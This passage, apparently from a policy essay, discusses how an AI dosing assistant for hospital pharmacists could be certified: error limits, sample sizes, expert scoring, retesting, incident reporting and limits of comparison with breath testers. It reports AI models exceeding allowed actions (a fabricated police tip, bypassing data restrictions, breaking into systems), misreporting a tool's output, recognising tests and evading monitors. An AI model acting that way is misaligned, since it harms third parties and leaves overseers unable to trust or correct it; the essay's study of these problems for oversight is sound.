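Ordinary work provides too few errors to measure d well. If 1,000 outputs contain ten errors and a reviewer catches two, the measured d is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Testers could add known errors, much as the Houston Forensic Science Center slips test samples into casework, as long as someone intercepts any that the reviewer misses before they can do harm. The added errors would need to be rare, or reviewers would become unusually alert. At one added error per 100 outputs, a test with 100 added errors takes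 10,000 outputs. A large hospital could spread the test over many doctors and several months, but it would have to repeat the test after a major update, since a more accurate tool may make its reviewers less careful.

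## What certifying an AI assistant would require

A hospital that tests its pharmacists with an AI assistant learns about one version of the assistant in one hospital. Certification would let other hospitals rely on the result. It is a statement by a recognised body that a defined product meets a defined standard for a defined use. The older arrangements contain most of the necessary parts, although none has them all:

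| Tool | Who decides | What they test | Threshold | After approval | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath tester (New Jersey) | State Supreme Court | The model, then each unit | Control samples from 0.095% to 0.105% | Recalibration every six months | Court excludes the readings |
| Retinal software | FDA | One locked version, in clinics | Sensitivity above 75%, specificity above 77.5% | Incident reports, review of major changes | FDA can order a recall |
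| Aircraft software | FAA or EASA | Mainly how engineers built it | 71 objectives at Level A | Control of changes, accident investigation | Regulator grounds the aircraft |
| Expert evidence (US federal courts) | Trial judge | The expert's method | No maximum error rate | Cross-examination | Another judge excludes it |
| Document review | The parties, then a judge | A sample of discarded documents | Often 70% to 80% recall | Opponent can object | Judge orders another search |
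| Legal research tools | Each lawyer | Single answers | None | Lawyer keeps checking | No procedure |
| Prescription AI (Utah) | State AI office | Past consultations, then live renewals | Full review of at least 250 patients | Doctors review fewer cases | State can cancel the pilot |

Legal research is the weakest case because nobody has defined what the tool must do, and nobody has the power to take it out of use. Breath testers have both a defined standard and an authority that can withdraw them. New Jersey could also trace the drivers affected by Dennis's work because its records showed which machine had tested each driver. An AI assistant would need an equally exact record of which version answered each question.

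### A certificate for one use

Suppose a supplier sells an assistant that drafts dose advice for hospital pharmacists. It reads the patient's record, looks up the drug in a dosing reference and writes a recommendation, which a pharmacist accepts, changes or rejects. A certificate for it could have these terms:

- It covers one version of the model, with its settings, its instructions, the dosing reference, and the calculators and records it can reach.
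- The intended use is drafting doses of 60 listed drugs for adult inpatients, for pharmacists who sign every recommendation. Chemotherapy and children are outside it.
- The reference standard is the judgement of a panel of specialists from other hospitals.
- There is one error limit for serious errors and another for minor ones.
- A laboratory independent of the supplier runs the tests on cases that the supplier has never seen.
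- Pharmacists also use the assistant on ordinary shifts, with some inserted errors.
- The supplier and the hospitals report incidents, and the certifier can suspend the certificate within a day.

The list of drugs matters because a general-purpose assistant will answer questions about any drug. If a pharmacist asks about something the certificate doesn't cover, such as a child's chemotherapy, the assistant should refuse or the screen should show that the certificate does not apply. The FDA's proposed competency benchmarks include a test of whether users can get a device to act outside its role, and a laboratory could use the same test on an assistant.

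### Error limits and sample sizes

A serious error is advice that could cause lasting harm or death if a nurse followed it, such as a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner. A minor error, such as an awkward dosing time, needs correcting but would do little harm.

Suppose pharmacists working without the assistant let through three serious errors in every 10,000 recommendations, and the hospital wants the assistant to do no worse. In the test with inserted errors, pharmacists caught 70% of the serious ones, so 30% would reach patients. The drafts may therefore contain serious errors at a rate of at most

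0.0003 ÷ 0.3 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. (If pharmacists also spoil some correct drafts, the limit has to be stricter.) For minor errors the hospital might accept 2%.

By the rule of three, the serious limit takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. That plan would reject many good assistants, so the certifier could run a longer test and allow an error or two. An assistant exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each of these plans. The last column is for an assistant whose true rate is one in 5,000:

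| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a much better assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

The certifier has to pick the plan in advance. Otherwise a supplier whose assistant made an error in the first 3,000 cases could keep extending the test until the results looked better. The certifier also uses the same 6,300 cases to test whether the rate of minor errors is below 2%. To show that it is, the assistant may make at most 107 minor errors (1.7%).

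The 70% is an estimate. If it came from 100 inserted errors, the true share could plausibly be 60%. The limit would then be 0.00075, and the longest plan would need about 8,400 cases.

An overall limit can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. If 5% of patients have failing kidneys and all the serious errors occur among them, an overall rate of one in 1,000 means a rate of one in 50 for those patients. Checking that the assistant meets the one-in-1,000 limit for them would take at least 3,000 cases from that group, while a random sample of 6,300 would include about 315.

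### How similar questions shrink the sample

Collecting 6,300 patient cases is slow, so a laboratory may be tempted to take 630 cases and write ten versions of each. But an assistant that misunderstands a case in one wording will often misunderstand it in the others. Statisticians adjust for this with an approximate formula:

effective sample = number of questions ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r],

where m is the number of questions per case and r is how closely results on the same case go together. If r is 0, they are unrelated. If r is 1, the assistant gets every version of a case right or every version wrong. The values of r below are only illustrative:

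| 6,300 questions made from | r | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 6,300 different cases | 0 | 6,300 |
| 630 cases, each in ten wordings | 0.3 | about 1,700 |
| 630 cases, each run ten times unchanged | 0.9 | about 690 |

With an effective sample of 1,700, two serious errors would be compatible with a true rate of 0.37%, nearly four times the limit. To make up for this, the laboratory would have to write about 23,300 questions from 2,330 cases, and it would probably be easier to collect cases from new patients. Two serious errors are too few to estimate r, but a hundred minor ones would give a fair estimate. The rewordings are still worth running as a test of consistency.

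### When the experts disagree

Three pharmacists from other hospitals could score each answer, writing down the doses they consider acceptable before they see it. A dose would count as correct if all three accept it and as an error if all three reject it. If they split, two senior specialists would read the full record and vote too. A majority of the five would decide whether the answer was an error and whether it was serious. Some of the answers should come from human pharmacists, without any scorer knowing which.

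A vote always produces a result, even when the evidence supports more than one dose. Dropping such cases would make the test easier, since they are often the hard ones. The laboratory could instead mark them as disputed, check whether the assistant warned the pharmacist about the disagreement, and publish the error rate with and without these cases.

This choice can determine whether the assistant passes. If 3% of the 6,300 cases (189) are disputed, and the stricter experts would call 2% of those answers serious errors, they add about four errors, enough for the assistant to fail a plan that allows two. The laboratory therefore needs a rule before it sees the answers, as researchers did for inconclusive answers in the firearm studies. The best rule is probably to let the majority verdict decide whether the assistant passes and to report the stricter count beside it on the certificate.

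### After the supplier updates the model

Six months later the supplier replaces the model with one that scores higher on public benchmarks. The certificate does not cover the new model, because nobody has tested it on the hospital's patients, and a model with a better average score can still make a new kind of serious error. The hospital keeps using the old version until the new one passes.

The retest can take much less work than the first test. The laboratory runs both versions on the stored cases. If the advice is the same in 5,900 of the 6,300, those cases keep their old scores and the experts need to score only the other 400. The laboratory should also replace some of the cases each time, perhaps a fifth, because a supplier that learns which cases its assistant failed can fix only those.

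Smaller changes need less:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Full accuracy test, then a test with pharmacists |
| New patients or drugs, such as children | Full test for the added group |
| New wording in the instructions | Rerun the stored cases and score every changed answer |
| Updated dosing reference | Cases involving the changed drugs, plus a random sample of others |
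| Connection to a new records system | Check that values arrive correctly, then rerun a sample |
| New screen layout | Test with pharmacists only |
| Security fix outside the assistant | Confirm that a stored sample gives the same answers |

Seemingly trivial changes to an AI assistant's instructions can do a lot of damage. If a hospital adds a line asking for shorter answers, the assistant might leave out warnings about kidney function.

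All of this assumes that the supplier announces its updates and keeps the old version running during the retest. A hospital can ask for both in its contract. If the supplier withdraws the old version early, the hospital has to go back to working without the assistant, so its pharmacists need to keep practicing without it.

### What existing schemes certify

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general certification law. A provider must show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. If AI is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, it generally follows the procedure for that product. The dosing assistant would probably fall into this group. The high-risk list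 includes legal research tools for judges but not those for lawyers.

The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions, but it sets no maximum error rate. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a system that conforms to one of the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. The rest are still under development.

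The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were missing. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that repurposes somebody else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A hospital that buys a general assistant and instructs it to advise on doses may therefore have to do the conformity assessment itself. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the first assessment. This exception is much like the FDA's change control plans.

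To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an auditor checks whether it has a working system for managing AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and a way of correcting problems. A company could hold this certificate while its dosing assistant made a serious error in one draft out of 50, provided it had followed its own procedures. Draeger's workshop similarly held a quality-management certificate but had no accreditation for measuring temperature. The certificate is still useful to a certifier, because a company with no record of its changes could not say which version the laboratory had tested.

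Private schemes vary more. The engineering association IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses systems for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines a review of a company's controls with tests designed to make the agent misbehave, and links the result to insurance. These tests examine the product itself, but an agent that resists manipulation can still recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

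The advantage of insurance is that an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose three serious errors in 10,000 drafts reach patients and each leads to a claim of $50,000. The insurer must charge at least $15 per draft to break even, and a supplier that halves its errors could pay half as much. But patients often never learn that a dose was wrong. If only one in five affected patients makes a claim, the break-even premium falls to $3 and the supplier has much less reason to improve.

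### The audits that six companies accepted

Six American companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the 31st, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date.

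The controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Evidence that they work would be useful to anyone connecting an assistant to patient records, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant gets doses right. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. An audit with no published standard and no deadline falls far short of certification, but it could be a first step if the auditors publish what they checked.

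### What incident reports would have to catch

A certifier also needs to hear about failures that the tests missed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives an idea of how hard that is. It describes Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing data restrictions, and using link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

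Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model used a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders to send an invented tip from a supposed witness. According to the police dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October.

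The victim could not have reported this incident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. A search for broken rules might also have missed it. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

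A company can also miss incidents when it searches its own records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, and that a fourth case, from January, came to light in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

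btw.media warns against treating three incidents in 141,000 runs as a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, set-up and opportunity to do harm. An incident count is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but measuring how often it goes wrong requires a planned sample.

The dosing assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose it cannot open a patient's latest kidney result, so it finds a login in a shared file and reads the result from a database that the hospital never meant it to use. The dose is correct, so an accuracy test records a success and the pharmacist has nothing to correct. Reports for a certified assistant would have to cover what it did as well as what it wrote. The hospital would have to log the model version, the instructions, every tool the assistant used and every record it read or changed. Somebody other than the supplier should search a sample of those logs.

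Reporting deadlines should also limit how long a supplier takes to detect an incident. The AI Act generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, and less if someone has died. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the false tip, so it would have met a 15-day limit even though 81 days had passed since the event. A certifier could also require suppliers, for example, to search each month's logs by the end of the next month. The US government has so far relied on a general demand. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October its AI task force told developers to report incidents.

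Pharmacists' corrections are the other main source of evidence. If a hospital group produces 10,000 drafts a month, an assistant at the error limit makes about ten serious errors, of which the pharmacists catch about seven. The certifier could suspend the certificate whenever pharmacists report 14 or more in a month, since an assistant at the limit would reach that number by chance only about 1% of the time. A fall in reports is harder to interpret, because either the assistant has improved or the pharmacists have stopped noticing errors. Inserting a few known errors into the drafts and counting how many the pharmacists catch would show which.

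### The case against certification

Certifying an AI assistant could cost about $158,000 for scoring alone, if three experts each spent five minutes on each of 6,300 cases at $100 an hour. The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act costs far less, at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026). Even so, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She calls the recent changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly provided extra time.

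Costs like these are hard to justify for an assistant that summarises meetings, because a mistake does little harm and attendees can correct it. They are easier to justify for dosing, because if two hundred hospitals shared the scoring bill, each would pay about $790, much less than one serious overdose is likely to cost. Certification makes most sense for uses like dosing, where many professionals ask similar questions and an error can do great harm.

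Delay can also hurt patients. At 10,000 drafts a month, with three serious errors per 10,000 drafts reaching patients, a new version that halved the error rate would prevent nine serious errors in six months. But nobody knows before the test whether the new version is better. If it doubled the error rate instead, it would add 18 over the same period. The laboratory can shorten the wait by running the new version in shadow deployment while the old one is still in use.

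False assurance worries me less as a reason to reject certificates than as a reason to word them carefully.

Pharmacists who see a certificate may check the drafts less closely. If the share of serious errors they catch falls from 70% to 40%, the number reaching patients doubles, from three to six per 10,000 drafts, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A logo is more likely to mislead them than a certificate that gives the measured error rates, the drugs covered and the date of the last test with pharmacists. A certificate can also mislead if the model detected the test and behaved differently because of it, which is another reason to keep sampling real cases.

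Large suppliers can bear all this more easily than small ones. To recover the $158,000, a company with 200 hospital customers would need $790 from each, while one with three would need about $52,500. The EU's changes simplify obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Simplifying the paperwork is sensible, but loosening the error limit would give patients less protection at hospitals that chose a small supplier. A health service could instead pay for the case collection and the expert panel and let any supplier take the test for a small fee.

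## Where the comparison with older tools fails

The certificate for a dosing assistant takes nearly all its terms from older approvals, which worked partly because of the kind of tools they covered. A breath tester, for example, measures one thing, follows known physics and gives the same reading whether or not anyone is checking it. A badly adjusted unit gives wrong readings only for the drivers who blow into it. An AI assistant differs on each of these points, though some of the differences are smaller than they look.

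### Open-ended inputs and uneven ability

A trial of 900 people could support relying on IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, because later patients would also be adults with diabetes, photographed with the same model of camera. Nobody can draw a similarly representative sample for a general-purpose assistant. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for representative testing to be practical.

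Professions already license people by testing them on a sample of what they need to know, as medicine does with doctors. This works only if people who do well on the sample rarely have dangerous gaps elsewhere.

Language models appear at first to meet this condition. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation, meaning that a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest.

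That result helps show which models are better overall, but a licensing body also needs to know where a good model is weak. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that a few scores will not reveal those weaknesses. Across 45 models, scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.66, which fell to 0.09 after the researchers allowed for each model's general ability. Knowing which of two equally good models is better at one task is therefore almost no help in predicting which is better at another. Pharmacists' abilities are uneven too, but they have all completed similar courses and supervised practice, and they usually know which subjects they never studied.

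An exam can also rank models correctly while making them look better than they are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on the written questions. The two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.94), so the multiple-choice exam was useful for choosing between models but a poor test of whether any was good enough. Access to sources would probably have helped. In *AusClinBench* (2026), all ten models answered Australian clinical questions more accurately when they could search the web, reaching between 84% and 95%.

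Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. In *AusClinBench*, the models' answers stayed the same after rewording 67% to 93% of the time. When one model took the test twice with identical wording, 97% of its answers matched. The researchers reworded only 15 questions, so the rates are rough, but rewording seems to have changed more answers than random variation did. Older models could be far more erratic. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 scored zero on two versions of a task and nearly 100% on slightly different ones.

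In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven AI systems six patient cases twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. In one case of a degenerative neck condition, only one system passed with the options, but all seven passed without them. The researchers had picked cases they expected the systems to fail, and some of the changes may be chance variation between runs. Even so, a certifier should test an assistant in the format its users will see.

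### No law to fill the gaps between tests

New Jersey's coordinators test an Alcotest at only a few alcohol concentrations. They can trust its readings in between because the amount of infrared light that alcohol absorbs changes smoothly with its concentration. A machine that is right at 0.08% and 0.16% is very unlikely to be badly wrong at 0.12%. No such law applies to a language model, so an assistant that gives the right dose for patients who weigh 60 and 80 kilograms may still get it wrong for one who weighs 70.

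Ordinary software has no such law either. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next, as the Alcotest did when a driver gave a third breath. But engineers can read a program's code and sometimes prove that it will never do a particular thing. Interpretability research aims for something similar with neural networks by examining the numbers inside a model to work out how it produced an output.

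Researchers can already explain some individual errors by tracing a model's internal activity. In one test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a software tool returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and claimed that the tool had produced it. The researchers found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had outweighed the tool's result. The explanation is useful, but it does not show how often the model would misreport a surprising blood test result in the same way.

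Interpretability can also be used to warn of errors as they happen. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained a detector on models' internal activity to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false claim as more suspicious 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On kinds of data not seen in training, the figure fell to between 64% and 66%. As with the models it checks, the detector's good results on one kind of question do not carry over reliably to another.

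Statistical trends can partly take the place of a physical law. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicts how well models will do on maths problems in a language left out of the analysis. The predictions were typically within about three percentage points for the average model and six for an individual model, but some errors were much larger. One model scored 23% in English, where the trend implied 75%. Someone deciding whether to rely on that model would need to know this, and could find out only by testing it in English.

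### Mistakes that models share

When Marc Dennis skipped the thermometer check, only the machines he had calibrated were in doubt. A mistake in a popular language model can reach doctors, pharmacists and patients on the same day. If a doctor gets a wrong dose from a model and the pharmacist checks it with the same model, the check may not catch the error.

The obvious remedy is to ask a different model, but this works well only if the two make different mistakes. If each model is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

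p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models judging whether claims were true. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found averages of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 models on two sets of questions. The table applies these figures to two models that are each wrong 5% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is |
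|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.38 | 2.1% | 41% |
| 0.46 | 2.4% | 49% |

Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, which would alert the user. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Combined with the last row of the table, the 60% figure means that two models would agree on a wrong answer in about 1.5% of cases.

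A second opinion would therefore expose about 70% of the first model's errors. That is well worth having, but a user who assumed that the models failed independently would expect 98%. These figures are rough because they combine studies of different models and questions.

Choosing the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims. For models from the same family, the figure was 8.4% or 9.8%, depending on the method. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

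Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), so no vote could have produced the right answer. In Sharma and colleagues' deliberately hard set of 32 medical cases, all seven systems failed 11, and on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases most systems chose the same wrong option.

One likely cause is that models learn from the same texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions whose answers changed when officials corrected a published text. Five models often gave neither answer, but when they gave one of the two, it was the uncorrected one 45% of the time. The corrected EU regulation requires a certain test of plastics for food packaging, but all five models said the test was optional, so a lawyer could not have found the error by comparing their answers.

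Human professionals also share mistakes, because they read the same textbooks, but probably to a lesser degree than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. One advantage of shared errors is that a supplier can correct a known error for every user at once, which no medical school can do for its graduates.

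Finding the error is the hard part, and new evidence is more likely to reveal it than another opinion. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three sets of questions, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. In one experiment, an instruction to argue the opposite case changed none of the 746 agreed answers. Documents containing counter-evidence overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers, but also 3% to 6% of the right ones. Because right answers are much more common, the two groups of overturned answers could be similar in size. A person should therefore check each overturned answer before anyone acts on the new one.

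### Test questions in the training data

A language model learns from huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of a published exam later used to test it. Researchers call this contamination. A breath tester does not have this problem, because it cannot memorise the alcohol solutions that a coordinator uses to check it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* repeated its analysis without 154 of the 568 questions to guard against leaked answers.

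Contamination can make an unsafe assistant look safe. Suppose the limit for serious errors is one in 1,000, as in the dosing example, and an assistant really makes one in 500. If half of the test cases have leaked and it makes no errors on those, its measured rate will be one in 1,000, which meets the limit.

Testers can prevent most of this by using new cases and keeping them secret. Sharma and colleagues published only four of their 32 cases for this reason. But they ran all 32 through public chatbots, so the chatbot companies received the other 28 questions, though not the answers. A certifier would need a contract that stopped the supplier from keeping test cases or training on them.

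### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using software that identified laboratory conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their emissions controls fully during a test, but on the road they released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven.

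Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive code themselves, so investigators could look for it and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A language model, however, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the models could pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

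Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. When asked directly, Opus 4.6 was better than both at telling tests from real use. Anthropic's system card reports these results. It also explains that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment because the model had talked so much about being tested in Apollo's preliminary work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal signals that separated tests from ordinary conversation in all six models studied, although the models rarely mentioned tests in their answers.

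Recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently in one, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an AISI report which found that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously.
- *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that awareness of a test significantly changed safety behaviour, with different effects in different models.
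- In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing some internal signals linked to test recognition led to more misbehaviour. Suppressing them may also have disturbed other parts of the model.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual.

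A safety test may therefore make a model look better than it is, and nobody can yet say by how much.

People also behave better when they know someone is watching, which is why the Houston Forensic Science Center hides test samples in ordinary casework. The same approach works for testing an assistant's everyday accuracy, because a shadow deployment on real patients' records contains no artificial test for the assistant to recognise. Where testers have to invent a case, a more plausible task may help, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that recognition depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario is.

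Rare misconduct is much harder to test for. Suppose a certifier wants to know whether an assistant would use a login it found by accident. Ordinary records seldom contain such an opportunity, so the certifier has to stage one, and the model may detect the staging. Waiting for real cases takes too long. By the rule of three, ruling out misuse at a rate of one in 100,000 drafts would take 300,000 drafts with no misuse. A hospital group producing 10,000 drafts a month would need two and a half years, and the count would have to restart for each new model.

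The alternative is to monitor the assistant and stop it before it does harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from an AI system's actions and other evidence, what it is up to and whether it is working as it should. In a December 2026 report for AISI, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

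Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, up from about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at avoiding detection in a simulated test where the monitor saw only their actions, and some models sometimes behaved differently when monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

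### What narrower uses and better tests can repair

Some of these differences come from using a general-purpose assistant for everything or testing it badly. Others would remain even in a narrow, carefully tested product:

| Difference | What narrower uses or better tests can repair | What no present method removes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended inputs | A short list of tasks and a fixed form make a fair sample possible | No sample represents every use of an assistant that will answer anything |
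| No theory of failure | Extra tests where an error would do most harm | Nobody can reliably predict failures between the tested cases |
| Shared errors | A calculator or an original document can check the answer | Different models may still fail together |
| Leaked questions | New, secret cases | Little, if the supplier never keeps the cases |
| Recognised tests | Hidden trials on real cases measure everyday accuracy | A staged test may not show how a model would behave in a rare, real situation |

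A hospital can make the dosing assistant more reliable by narrowing its use. If the software takes the drug, weight and kidney function directly from the patient's record, the pharmacist's wording no longer affects the answer. If an ordinary program also calculates the dose by a published formula, comparing the two doses will expose many of the model's mistakes, including some that another model would have repeated. However, pharmacists can then no longer ask about unusual cases in their own words.

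For the problems in the last column, a hospital can limit the damage instead of trying to prove that a failure will never happen. Aircraft designers do this when they add a backup for a part that might fail. If a hospital cannot test whether an assistant would misuse a login, it can give the assistant read-only access to the records it needs and block its connection to everything else. Those restrictions are ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and test without relying on the model's behaviour.
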